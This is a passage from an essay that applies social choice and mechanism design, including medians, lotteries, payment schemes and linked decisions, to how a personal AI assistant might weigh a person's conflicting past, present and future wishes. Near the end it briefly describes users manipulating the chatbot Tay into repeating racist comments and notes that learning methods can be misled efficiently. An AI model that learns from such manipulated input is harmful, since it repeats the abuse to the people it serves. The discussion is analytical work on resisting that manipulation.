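The same reasoning suggests asking Alice how long a ban should last instead of whether to have one, though applying the model to this question is an inference. Suppose that on a Sunday she asks the assistant to refuse her takeaway orders for a while. The best length for her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 weeks, and only she knows it. Out of good intentions, she always wants one week more than that. If the assistant took her number literally, she would report one week more than the best length.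 If it subtracted a week to compensate, she would report two weeks more.

Suppose instead that the assistant accepts only "short" or "long" as an answer, and responds with a ban of 1.5 or 6.5 weeks. If the best length for her is 3 weeks, she wants 4, which is equally far from both. She prefers the short ban if the best length is under 3 weeks and the long ban if it is over 3 weeks. She therefore has no reason to lie, and the assistant learns which side of 3 weeks she is on, which is the most it can learn from talk in this example. The numbers use a formula from Wolitzky's notes, which assumes that a person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the length they want. If she wanted a ban at least 2.5 weeks longer than is best for her, even these two answers would stop working.

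Comparisons can also be more credible than claims. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh about a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer has no reason to believe a seller who praises both. But a seller who doesn't care which one he sells has no reason to lie about which is better, and in the example his honesty raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Alice could similarly tell the assistant which of two future objections deserves less attention, but she would have to not care which one it set aside, and usually she does. Wolitzky notes that it isn't clear whether such equilibria survive once the speaker cares even slightly which option is chosen.

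### How well people judge the self they bind

A person can be honest and still be wrong about their later self. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) tested this in the Philippines with a rural bank and 913 people from low-income areas. Everyone received a free savings account and a personal plan with a goal, a date and regular instalments. A random half could also sign up for an account that made the plan binding. Those who signed up chose their own penalty for missing payments, which would go to charity.

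Of those offered the account, 27% took it, and 55% of these defaulted. The defaulters paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of them defaulted immediately after opening the account, so few gained much in savings. Most clients either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. If unexpected bills had caused the defaults, one would expect people to have stopped at various points. John favors the explanation that people set penalties too weak to overcome their own temptation. The 55% figure is based on only about 120 people, but other experiments have found similar results. In an earlier study in the Philippines, smokers agreed to forfeit their savings if they failed a nicotine test after six months, and 66% of those who signed up failed it.

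On average, people offered the binding account still saved 429 pesos more by their goal date than the comparison group, whose members saved an average of 27. John also notes that people may gain from trying to save even if they fail. The results show that a person can sincerely want to save and still misjudge how hard the later self will resist, but they don't show that people shouldn't bind themselves.

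John found that, among people with equally inconsistent preferences, those more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Eagerness to bind a later self is therefore a poor sign of self-knowledge, and may even suggest a lack of it. An assistant wouldn't solve the problem by refusing to release the money. John offered another quarter of the people an account that could lock their savings until they reached a goal date or amount, and 79% of those who took it made no deposits after the opening one. An assistant that made the payments itself might do better, but people who had made a mistake could no longer get out, as they could in John's experiment for a day's wage.

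Childbirth gives a different kind of evidence because the later self's state is extreme and temporary. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women at several points how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. A month before the birth and in early labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. They preferred to avoid pain during active labour, but a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia.

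The wish during labour may have been a lapse, which the women disowned both before and after. Their return to the first preference supports this reading, since by then they knew what labour was like. But the women who wanted to avoid anaesthesia weren't in much pain when asked, and people who aren't suffering may underestimate pain they remember as well as pain they expect. If so, the agreement between the selves before and after is weaker evidence than it seems, because both could be making the same mistake.

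In *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia*, the preferences stated by women recruited from prenatal classes did not predict who later had an epidural, although earlier research had found that such preferences did. Whether a woman has an epidural also depends on things other than her wishes, such as how fast the labour goes, so the result doesn't show how many of the women changed their minds.

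### When the present self disowns the past

A present self can also disown an earlier one, as Alice did when she told the assistant to disregard her health request. She can use any of the three forms, giving a false account of what she wanted ("I only said that to please my doctor"), discrediting her former self ("I was being a puritan") or cancelling the instruction.

Most cancellations are harmless. Someone who asked for a table on Friday and now wants Saturday isn't cheating anyone, because the earlier self didn't want to prevent a change of mind. Cancellation is a problem only when the earlier self expected it and asked the assistant to refuse it. Schelling's drunk friend does this when he says to ignore his sober self, who he claims never had the courage to speak out about his wife or his employer. He may be partly right, but helpers usually side with the sober friend, whom they will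 have to face the next day.

In *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics*, Burcher takes the opposite view about women in labour. He accepts that labour reduces a woman's ability to make and communicate decisions, and that a birth plan can be a form of Ulysses contract, an attempt to make binding choices before that happens. But he argues that the choices she makes during labour, if they are clear, should override the ones she made before.

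The two cases differ in what the later self has learned. A woman giving birth for the first time couldn't have known what she was refusing when she refused an epidural, whereas the drunk friend has discovered nothing about driving. They also differ in who is harmed if the helper makes a mistake. If the helper wrongly obeys the birth plan, the woman objecting to it suffers the pain, but if the helper wrongly gives up the keys, the harm falls on the friend's later selves and other people on the road. Alice's burger falls in between, since she already knew what a craving was like when she made her health request, but a single dinner does little harm.

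The assistant does have one advantage when Alice disowns her past. Its records hold the earlier request in her own words, so she can't misreport it as easily as she can invent next month's opinion, and the assistant can check whether she foresaw this evening's argument. But the self who made the request is gone and will never complain if the assistant wrongly ignores her. If it wrongly ignores next month's Alice, she can say so then, and it can do better next time.

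If the assistant obeys every order to ignore a person's earlier or later selves, it hands the decision to one self. Obeying every order to ignore later selves amounts to the crude rule "always obey the first" again. The first self to speak on a subject settles it for good, so nobody can revise an instruction after learning from experience, and Alice has a reason to issue orders early about anything she might someday want to control. Obeying every order to ignore earlier selves amounts to the other crude rule, "always obey the latest". Nobody can then bind themselves, and Ulysses' crew untie him as soon as he asks.

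## Rules under which a false report gains nothing

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply if the selves' wishes have a suitable structure, if the rule leaves part of the decision to chance, or if only two outcomes are possible. Theorists worked these cases out for elections, where everyone knows who the voters are. Within one person's life, it is debatable which selves count as voters, and the present self makes most of the arguments about that.

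### Wishes that lie along a line

Omar, an invented gamer, wants his assistant to cap the hours he plays each week. The assistant takes five selves into account. As a student Omar wanted 25 hours, and in the year of his exams he wanted 10. He now wants 20. The assistant expects him to want 15 in a few years and 5 once he has children.

Wishes about a number are single-peaked if each self has one favourite number and, of any two numbers on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. Most people probably feel this way about bedtimes or monthly savings.

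If the assistant sets the cap at the mean of the five reports, honest reports give a cap of 15. But Omar can raise it to the 20 he wants by reporting 45, which brings the total to 100. The median, the middle number when the five stand in order, is also 15, and Omar can't raise it. Whether he reports 20, 45 or 100, two reports are still below 15 and two above. If he reports less than 15, the cap moves further from 20. The other four reports give him a menu of caps from 10 to 15, and an honest report gets him the best of these. Unlike the veto, the median also leaves the other selves nothing to gain from a false report when their turn comes.

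Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median is strategy-proof when wishes are single-peaked, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023). He also showed that the median option would beat any other in a majority vote between the two. In 1980 Hervé Moulin found the whole family of such rules. The assistant may add fixed ballots, as long as they number fewer than the selves, and take the median of all the ballots. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) describes these as the only strategy-proof rules that don't use chance, treat all voters alike and never pick an option when another would make someone happier and no one less happy.

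With five selves, the assistant can add four ballots. If it puts them all at 0, Omar gets the lowest cap that any self wants, which is 5. If it puts them all at 8, perhaps on a doctor's advice, he gets 8, because 8 is the middle ballot unless every self wants more or every self wants less. So the assistant can let its own view of what is good for Omar affect the cap without giving him a reason to lie.

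Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point to the median as a way to combine people's ratings of an AI's answers. Raters gain nothing by giving a false rating, provided they care only about moving the median closer to their honest rating. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 he wanted, but the median stays at 6.

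An assistant that uses ratings to choose between options doesn't meet that condition, because a self cares about which option wins. Suppose Alice's assistant takes the median rating of each dish and orders the dish with the higher median. Tonight's Alice rates the burger 5 and the salad 4. Of her two other selves, one rates them 3 and 6, and the other rates them 8 and 9. The medians are 5 for the burger and 6 for the salad, so she gets the salad, which both other selves prefer. If she instead rates the burger 10, its median rises to 8 and she gets the burger.

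Wishes about a single number can also fail to be single-peaked. Suppose Omar's team practises 20 hours a week. With a cap of 15 he would lose his place and still have few free evenings, so he would rather have 10. He therefore gains by reporting 10, which lowers the cap from 15 to 10. Some people find it easier to play no games than to play a little, so their worst option lies in the middle. Theorists call such wishes single-dipped and usually study them in decisions about where to put something nobody wants nearby, such as a waste plant. If all of Omar's selves were like this, each would want either no gaming or no cap, and the assistant could hold a vote between the two without rewarding a false report, though a person may well have moderate selves too.

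Taking the median works less well when the assistant must set several numbers at once. Suppose three selves divide 30 free hours between gaming, studying and friends. One wants 20, 5 and 5, another wants 5, 20 and 5, and another wants 5, 5 and 20. The median for each activity is 5, which leaves 15 hours unassigned. The assistant needs another rule to divide these hours, and that rule can give the selves a reason to lie again.

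Even where the median works, it only stops Omar from misreporting his own number. He can still disown the selves who disagree with him, for example by saying that the exam year was a one-off or that he may never have children.

| What Omar does | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 20 honestly | 15 | 15 |
| Reports 45 | 20 | 15 |
| Gets the assistant to discard the selves who want 10 and 5 | 20 | 20 |
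| Convinces it that as a father he will want 20, not 5 | 18 | 20 |

The last row is the most worrying because the median does worse than the mean there. The median depends on how many selves are on each side, so Omar only has to move one of them across to get everything he wants, and he can do that with a single false forecast that nobody can check for years.

Discarding selves can also undo the protection against exaggeration. If the assistant drops only the father, four numbers remain (10, 15, 20 and 25), with no single middle one. People usually average the middle two, which gives 17.5. But if Omar reports 25 instead of 20, the average rises to 20. To prevent this, the assistant has to decide in advance always to take the lower of the two, or always the higher.

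### Drawing a self by lot

If the selves' wishes have no such structure, the assistant can still use chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes a scheme that draws one ballot at random from everyone's and chooses the option ranked first on it. Economists call this random dictatorship.

Omar's present self can't gain by lying if the assistant draws one self's ballot by lot and follows it. If the lot picks another self's ballot, what he wrote makes no difference. If it picks his, he gets whatever he put at the top, so he should put his favourite there. Nothing he writes, including how strongly he claims to feel, changes his chance of being picked. The assistant can give some selves better odds than others, as long as no self's report affects the odds.

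Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery between rules of two kinds. In one kind, a single voter's ballot determines the outcome, and in the other, the outcome always comes from one fixed pair of options. He finds such rules "unattractive" for group decisions.

One reason is that they can miss compromises that both selves would prefer. Suppose Nadia's past self values the deposit at 10 and the trip at 0, while her present self values the trip at 10 and the deposit at 0. Both would value a short trip and a slightly smaller deposit at 9. If the assistant picks one self at random and follows its wishes, each can expect only 5.

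The two selves can't reach the compromise by voting for it. If the past self names the compromise, the present self does better by naming the trip, because that gives it an even chance of 10 from the trip or 9 from the compromise, which is worth 9.5 on average. The past self can reason the same way, so both name their favourites. Gibbard shows that the problem is general. With three or more options, any strategy-proof rule that never produces a lottery everyone would exchange for another must be an ordinary dictatorship.

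For small choices that come up often, such as Friday's film, a draw may be a good rule. Over a year each self gets its way about as often as its odds suggest, and no single loss matters much. A draw works less well for plans that need many steps. Suppose Nadia's assistant draws one of her three selves every month. Two of them want to keep saving, but the present self will spend the fund if she is drawn even once. The chance that the fund survives a year is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%, even though two of the three selves want to keep it. A monthly draw favours whichever self needs to win only once. The assistant could instead draw once for the whole year, which gives the fund a two-in-three chance, but somebody has to decide whether a year of saving counts as one decision or twelve.

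The present self can also ask again. If Nadia loses the draw in the morning and makes the same request in slightly different words at lunch and in the evening, she has a 70% chance of winning at least once. To prevent this, the assistant would have to recognise all three as the same request and stand by the first result.

A drawn self may also have no single favourite. Nadia's past self might like two flats equally while her other selves strongly prefer one of them. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no general way of handling ties, including letting the other selves break them, keeps the rule both efficient and strategy-proof, even if strategy-proofness is weakened considerably.

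Someone who made decisions by drawing one of their selves by lot would often have to carry out the wishes of a self who no longer exists. Pettigrew argues that rationality doesn't require equal weights for all one's selves, because equal weights could alienate a person from their own decisions. He describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. If the assistant drew one of Bill's selves by lot, it would almost certainly refuse him. Pettigrew suspects that Bill is still an atheist at heart and that fear is interfering with his choice, in which case refusing might be right. But the assistant would be just as likely to refuse him if he had sincerely changed his mind.

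### Questions with two answers

Although nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two options, the present self can gain by choosing the question.

Suppose Omar asks his assistant to decide whether the cap should be 20 hours or 25. The selves who want 5, 10, 15 and 20 all vote for 20, which wins four to one. Every vote is honest, but a cap of 15, which Omar left out, would have beaten 20 by three to two.

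The assistant could insist on comparing each proposal with the cap already in force. This helps if the cap is 15, since every proposal to raise it would lose. But if the cap is 5, the self who wants 15 would rather have 20 than 5, so a proposal to raise the cap to 20 passes by three to two, and Omar has no reason to propose 15. To stop him, the assistant itself would have to put other proposals to the vote.

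Sometimes no option beats all the others, as when Nadia's selves voted on the deposit, the trip and the course in two rounds. Her present self had to vote falsely to get even its second choice. If it can word the question, it can get its first choice with honest votes just by asking "deposit or trip?"

If the pair of options never changed, she could not influence how they were worded. The drawback, which Kleine Buening and colleagues point out in their proof about strategy-proof training methods, is that in some situations both options in a fixed pair are nearly worthless to everyone.

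Gibbard's second scheme picks two options at random after the ballots are in, then decides between them by majority vote. Nobody can control which pair is drawn or gain by lying, but the scheme can choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Suppose all of Nadia's selves prefer the deposit to a timeshare and the timeshare to lottery tickets. One time in three the draw leaves out the deposit, and she ends up with the timeshare even though all her selves preferred the deposit.

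The scheme's outcome also depends on which options go into the hat. In the first savings example, where only Nadia's present self puts the trip ahead of the deposit, the trip wins only if the draw leaves out the deposit, which happens a third of the time. If she lists Spain, Portugal and Italy as separate trips, six of the ten possible pairs leave out the deposit, and a trip wins in each of those.

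Conitzer and colleagues describe a similar effect in ordinary voting. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Conitzer and colleagues add that the points system Nadia's assistant used also works badly with near-duplicates. If Nadia lists Spain and Portugal separately, and all her selves rank Spain just above Portugal, the deposit and Spain each get 7 points, so Spain wins on the tie-break. In the original example, she had to lie about her ranking to get a tie.

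A rule that draws one self at random doesn't have this weakness, because the chosen self picks its favourite from whatever is on the list. But the number of selves in the draw matters a great deal.

### How many selves a person has

Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) note in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics* that economists who study the welfare of people who choose inconsistently commonly assume that a person has multiple selves. They ask which of these selves has authority. An assistant also has to decide how many selves there are, although a person's life has no marked boundaries between them.

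Suppose Omar says that the past year should count as three selves instead of one, because he changed jobs in the spring and moved house in the autumn, and that all three wanted 20 hours. He may believe this. The last line of the table uses a rule in which the assistant starts from a default of 15 hours and moves only as far as it must to stay between the lowest and highest reports.

| Rule | Present self counted once | Present self counted three times |
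|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15 hours | 16.4 hours |
| Median | 15 hours | 20 hours |
| Majority vote between 15 and 20 | 15 wins, 3 to 2 | 20 wins, 4 to 3 |
| Draw by lot | 20% chance of 20 hours | 43% chance of 20 hours |
| Nearest to a default of 15 | 15 hours | 15 hours |

Voting theorists study a closely related trick, voting several times under different names, and call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from it. Conitzer and colleagues remark that this matters for votes over the internet but not for a meeting where people raise their hands. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* cites a complete list of the efficient rules that resist the trick on a line. In an example from *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018), a voter named Bob can move a facility to a place he prefers either by reporting falsely or by adding a false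 ballot to his honest one. Under the median, Omar can't gain by reporting falsely, but he can gain by adding ballots that each honestly state what he wants.

The default rule resists both extra copies and disowning. It belongs to Moulin's family, since it has the same effect as putting all the fixed ballots at 15. Extra copies of Omar don't change the lowest or the highest report, so they don't change the cap. Disowning is harder, because he would have to get rid of every self who wants 15 or less. But the rule gives the selves almost no influence and leaves most of the power with whoever sets the default. With a default of 8, the cap stays at 8 although four of the five selves want at least 10.

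The assistant could instead weight stretches of time rather than selves. If the past year has a weight of 1, splitting it into three Omars gives each a weight of a third, which doesn't change the median, the vote or the odds in the draw. The assistant still has to decide whose wish stands for each stretch. If Omar wants 20 hours on Fridays and 5 on Sundays, and talks to his assistant only on Fridays, his Friday wish counts for the whole week. Dividing the week more finely would help only if the assistant also asked him on Sundays.

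Counting by time also leaves open how far back and how far ahead to count. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has recently lost interest in music and wants to study physics. On the same day, she gets an offer from a band and one from a university. Suppose she wanted music for ten years and has wanted physics for one. If every past year counts equally, music wins by ten to one. If each set of values counts once, the two tie. If the assistant adds forty future years in which it expects her to remain a physicist, physics wins by 41 to 10.

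Pettigrew rejects the view that past values should never count. He suggests giving more weight to selves closer to the present one. This would favour physics, but Blandine could then gain by telling her assistant that she hardly remembers the person who wanted to be in a band.

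## Making exaggeration costly

Using the median protects Nadia's savings plan from exaggeration, but the assistant then also disregards her urgent need when the boiler breaks. An assistant could respond to strong wishes and still discourage exaggeration if she had to give something up each time she claimed a strong wish. Between separate people, the obvious thing to give up is money.

### Paying to get one's way

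Suppose three neighbours share a garden and are deciding whether to keep a tree. Two of them would pay up to £60 and £30 to keep it, and the third would pay up to £50 to have it cut down. Each reports an amount, the larger total wins, and anyone whose report changes the result pays what the others lose overall. The third neighbour could get rid of the tree only by reporting more than £90, and he would then owe £90 for something worth £50 to him. Without the first neighbour's report, the tree would be cut down, by £50 to £30, so she pays the £20 difference and keeps a tree worth £60 to her. Her bill depends only on what the others report, so a false report can't lower it. The money has to leave the group, since a neighbour who expected to receive it could gain by changing his own report.

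Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) explains that it works because the person who behaves strategically bears the effects of doing so on everyone else.

Prices can also keep a single person honest. In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2015) consider someone who repeatedly asks for a good that is sometimes worth more to them than it costs to supply and sometimes less. If the person can pay, any fixed price between the two values works, because they buy only when the good is worth more than it costs.

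A charge can be too high as well as too low. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) deals with people who pay a charge on what they claim from a sum too small to cover every claim. If the charge is more than they would lose by claiming less, they understate their claims. Similarly, a charge that stopped Nadia from inventing emergencies might also stop her from mentioning the boiler.

The tree example has the same numbers as Nadia's plan, with each point worth £10. Her past and future selves wanted to keep the plan, with strengths of 6 and 3, and her present self wanted to drop it, with a strength of 5. Under the neighbours' rule, her present self would owe 9 points for dropping it. If she felt that loss at once, she would keep the plan. But if the charge falls later, she discounts it by β, her present bias, and will drop the plan whenever 9β is less than 5, or β is below about 0.56.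 Her later self then pays the charge and also loses the deposit.

If the assistant knew β, it could divide the charge by β. With a β of 0.5, the charge would be 18 points, which her present self would count as 9. Suppose the boiler breaks and her wish to drop the plan really is a 10. She is right to drop it and make the repair, but a later self still loses 18 points.

She also can't pay her later self directly, because requiring her present self to move this month's spending money into the deposit fund just makes her save. A fine that goes to charity, like those the savers chose in John's experiment, leaves less money for all her selves.

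### Costs that fall at once

The present self can't pass on to later selves an immediate burden that isn't money, such as an hour's wait. Uncertainty can be such a burden too. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) study a decision-maker who relies on a better-informed person with different aims and can answer each report with a lottery. Both dislike uncertain outcomes, so the decision-maker can discourage lying by attaching more uncertainty to the reports the person is tempted to make falsely.

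Omar's gaming cap shows how this might work, though applying the idea to him is an inference. Suppose his dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the cap and the hours he wants. The assistant offers him either a certain 15 hours or a coin toss between 14 and 20. If he really wants 20, his dissatisfaction is 25 with the 15 and averages 18 with the toss, so he takes the toss. If he wants 17, it is 4 with the 15 and 9 with the toss, so he takes the 15. He gets more hours on average when he wants more, and he has no reason to pretend. But the toss, which averages 17 hours, is worse for him than a certain 17.

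When a person always wants more than the decision-maker would choose, McGovern and colleagues' best scheme gives the lowest reports exactly what the person asks for, if the person and the decision-maker disagree little enough there. Higher reports each get a different lottery, except the highest, which all get the same one.

Costs that fall later can still discourage exaggeration in some circumstances. Bond and Sigurdsson (2018), in *Commitment Contracts*, find that a contract can combine commitment with flexibility if people who want to spend a lot now get little benefit from extra money later. This might be true of someone between jobs who is about to start a well-paid one. She can accept a later cut that would deter someone only pretending to be short of money.

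These contracts are harder to design when nobody can see how biased each person is. *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti, 2015) shows that a monopolist, and possibly even a planner, then restricts the flexibility of more inconsistent people. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2020) finds that the loss from present bias disappears as contracts get longer, even for people who don't foresee their own bias. But if firms don't know how biased their customers are, most customers save too little, even with longer contracts.

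### Rationing strong claims

A strong claim can also reduce a person's influence over other decisions, with no money involved. The best-known scheme of this kind is in Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007).

In their first example, two people choose between two options. Each prefers one of them with a strength of 1 or 2, and every combination is equally likely. Ideally the stronger wish would win, with a coin toss for ties. But both people would always say 2, so every disagreement would end in a coin toss. If they have two such decisions to make, the designer can require each of them to say 2 about one and 1 about the other. Someone who cares more about one decision will then say 2 about it, because they would rather win that one. Someone who cares equally about both must misstate one strength and can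 choose which at random.

In a longer draft, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) calculate that when the two people disagree and one cares more, separate votes go against that person half the time, and linked votes do so a quarter of the time.

The general scheme has three steps:

1. The designer takes K separate decisions of the same kind and works out how often each person should hold each possible wish.
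2. Each person reports a wish for every decision, and the reports must match those frequencies. Someone who should feel strongly half the time must make strong claims about exactly half the decisions.
3. The designer settles each decision as if the reports were true, using a rule that nobody could improve for one person, on average, without making it worse for another.

The third step gives people a reason to be honest. Since nobody can make strong claims everywhere, a person can lie only by moving strong claims between decisions, for example from one they care about to one they don't. The other people face the same mix of claims either way, so on average they lose nothing. If the liar gained, the designer could have built the same change into the rule and made one person better off without hurting anyone else. The rule couldn't be improved in this way, so the liar doesn't gain.

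Some lies remain, because real wishes rarely match their expected frequencies exactly. Someone who feels strongly half the time, at random, typically misses an even split by about 4 decisions out of 100, or 8 out of 400. The share of decisions in which the scheme forces people to lie shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of decisions halves it. It never quite disappears, and *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* shows that no finite number of linked decisions can reach full efficiency.

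Jackson and Sonnenschein originally claimed that people would tell as few lies as the frequencies allow. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected this in a comment on the paper, using an example with only one person. In a version with Alice's dinners, she must ask for a burger, a salad and soup once each over three nights, but she wants a burger on the first two nights and a salad on the third. Suppose soup is worth 0 to her when she wants a burger and 6 when she wants a salad, while salad is worth 4 when she wants a burger and 8 when she wants a salad. Asking for burger, soup, salad takes only one lie, but asking for burger, salad, soup, which takes two, gives her 10 points over the last two nights instead of 8.

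Ball and colleagues prove a looser limit. If a person might have n different wishes, the number of lies is at most n − 1 times the smallest possible number. With two possible wishes, such as strong and weak, the multiplier is one, so nothing changes. With more, the share of lies still shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate, so the main result holds.

### One credit for two months

A person's decisions usually come one after another. Jackson and Sonnenschein allow for this by letting people use up their strong claims as they go. Their result still holds if there are enough decisions and people are patient enough.

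They describe linking as a trade between a person's "different selves", meaning the same person caring a lot about one decision and a little about another. Those selves count each other's gains in full, but successive selves with present bias don't.

Suppose Nadia's assistant gives her one priority credit to cover two months. In the month she uses it, that month's wish overrides the plan. Her urgency each month is 1 or 3 with equal chance, and she learns it only when the month arrives. If it is 3 in the first month, she should use the credit. If it is 1, she should save it, because the second month's urgency will be 2 on average. The credit is then worth 2.5 on average, because half the time she gets 3 and the other half she gets an average of 2.

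Her present self weights the second month by β. When the first month's urgency is 1, using the credit now is worth 1 to her present self and saving it is worth 2β, so she uses it now if β is below 0.5. She also uses it now when the urgency is 3, so the credit then always goes to the first month. It is worth 2 on average, no more than if the assistant had picked the month by tossing a coin.

More months make linking work better between patient people, but they may not help Nadia. The table shows the average value of one credit over longer periods if her β is 0.45.

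| Months covered | Best use | Nadia expects her later selves to be patient | Nadia knows they will have the same bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The last column stays at 2 because the self in the second-to-last month will spend the credit whatever the urgency. Saving it for that self is worth only 2 on average, so the self in the month before spends it too, and so on back to the first month. Nadia does better if she wrongly expects to be patient later, because she then saves the credit until the last two months unless something urgent comes up.

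The assistant could avoid the problem by linking only decisions that are equally far ahead. If Nadia must choose on the first of January which week in February will get the credit, both sides of the comparison are in the future and β cancels out. This works for events planned in advance, such as a wedding, but not for urgent needs, such as a broken boiler.

The assistant could also link decisions that all concern the present. Suppose Alice asks tonight for a takeaway, a late film and no reminder about her tax return. The assistant can grant one of the three and ask her to choose. All three benefits come tonight, so she has no reason to misreport which one she wants most. But if she knows she will get a third of what she asks for, she can add requests she doesn't care about. To prevent this, the assistant would have to decide itself which questions go on the list.

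All these budgets depend on knowing how often strong wishes should occur. McGovern and colleagues find that linking decisions gains nothing if the decision-maker knows nothing about this and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Their result assumes that the person's wishes about each decision are separate and alike in form. An assistant with a year of records has some evidence, but a budget set in a healthy year could be much too small in a year of illness. McGovern and colleagues also describe work in which Ball and Kattwinkel limit the damage from wrongly set quotas and show that no other way of linking decisions could guarantee more.

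### When strong claims use up influence

An assistant doesn't have to fix the budget in advance. Guo and Hörner work out the best way to respond to someone's repeated requests without charging money, when only that person knows whether each one matters. The person always wants a yes, but a yes also causes a loss, which the benefit outweighs only when the need is high. The decision-maker wants to maximise the person's benefit minus this loss, and can reward restraint only through future decisions. For Nadia, the loss would fall on her other selves.

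In the best scheme, the person has a balance of requests that the decision-maker will grant with "no questions asked". Each use reduces the balance by one, and going without can raise or lower it. At first every decision is the right one. After a time that depends on the pattern of requests, the balance reaches one of its limits, and from then on the decision-maker grants either every request or none. Guo and Hörner also find that the scheme works less well when needs persist from one period to the next, as an illness does.

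Carrasco and Fuchs, in *From Equals to Despots*, find something similar in groups that repeatedly make a joint decision, such as the members of a monetary union. Each member's preferred policy changes over time, and only that member knows what it is. A member who reports an extreme preference gets more weight in the current decision and less in future ones, while one who reports a moderate preference gains future influence. If members are patient enough, the group can get arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome.

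But this only works if each member's influence keeps shifting. Under the best scheme, one member eventually becomes a permanent dictator, even though they all started as equals.

Within one life, the result depends on which selves trade influence. If they are time-slices, Nadia's present self makes the strong claim and her later selves lose influence as a result. A later self with a broken boiler might find that an earlier self had already used up that influence on a trip. If influence goes instead to the selves whose reports were moderate, it may end up with past selves who exist only in the records, and the assistant would then follow old plans whatever happens.

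The selves could also be parties that interact repeatedly. John mentions dual-self models, in which a person consists of a long-run planner and a short-run doer. The planner could lose influence after one strong claim and earn it back later, which is closer to what Carrasco and Fuchs assume. If the planner ended up in control, the assistant would hold Nadia to her plans even in an emergency. If the doer did, the assistant would give in to her every urge. The planner seems more likely to win, since a doer with present bias would give up its future influence for little in return. The problem with that outcome might not show until an emergency, such as the boiler breaking.

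An assistant could prevent the drift by restoring equal influence every January, but Nadia would then give up almost no future influence by making a strong claim in December. It could also forbid borrowing, as in a scheme by the economist Alessandra Casella in which voters receive one vote per period and can save votes but not borrow future ones. This would stop one Nadia from using influence that belongs to later ones, though she could still use everything that earlier Nadias had saved.

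### Learning from what people do

An assistant can also discourage false claims by learning from actions that already have consequences for the person. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) develop this idea in a later paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In their model, several people first act for themselves, and an AI infers what they want from their actions. It then acts to maximise their total benefit.

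If the first stage had no consequences, people could mislead the AI by acting as though they liked something more than they do. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out the most effective way to mislead a common learning method, so designers can't rely on it being too hard to find. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating racist comments within a day. They suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where users would have faced consequences for writing such things.

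To measure that cost, let w be the importance of a person's own action relative to what the AI then does. (Fickinger and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with present bias.) The person chooses an action to maximise

w × (value of their own action) + (expected value of what the AI does).

If all values are whole numbers from 0 to M, lying never produces a net gain when w is greater than M. For a single choice, this is because a false action loses at least 1 point, which counts w times, and can gain at most M from the AI. If values aren't whole numbers, the bound becomes M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best.

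This bound is hard to meet. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues note in their earlier paper that a person's own actions matter more when there are more of them, and less when the AI acts more often afterwards. Suppose Alice's assistant watches what she cooks for herself and then orders 30 dinners, with dinners rated from 0 to 10. For w to exceed 10, she would have to cook more than 300 dinners first.

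A smaller w still helps. In an example with three voters, each voter gives three options values that add up to 1, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. If the votes have no other consequences, a third of all possible sets of values give a voter a reason to lie in some situation. If each voter's own choice also matters to them as much as the group's, so that w is 1, the share falls to a ninth.

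A voter is tempted to misreport when the other two have split between her second and third choices. Suppose she values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win and is worth 0.4. With w at 1, she also gets the value of the option she votes for, which brings the honest vote to 0.83 and the false one to 0.8, so she votes honestly. For any w, the share of voters who would misreport in this situation is 1/(3 + 6w). At a w of 10 it is 1/63, but it never reaches zero, because some people like their two best options almost equally.

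Actions also reveal less than reports do. Fickinger and colleagues describe two people choosing among three options. One values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each would choose their own favourite, so the AI would never learn that the middle option has the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the AI reward each person for an option only the first time they choose it, which leads people to reveal their second and third choices as well. Nadia's assistant might discover the short trip this way.

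### Deeds done under temptation

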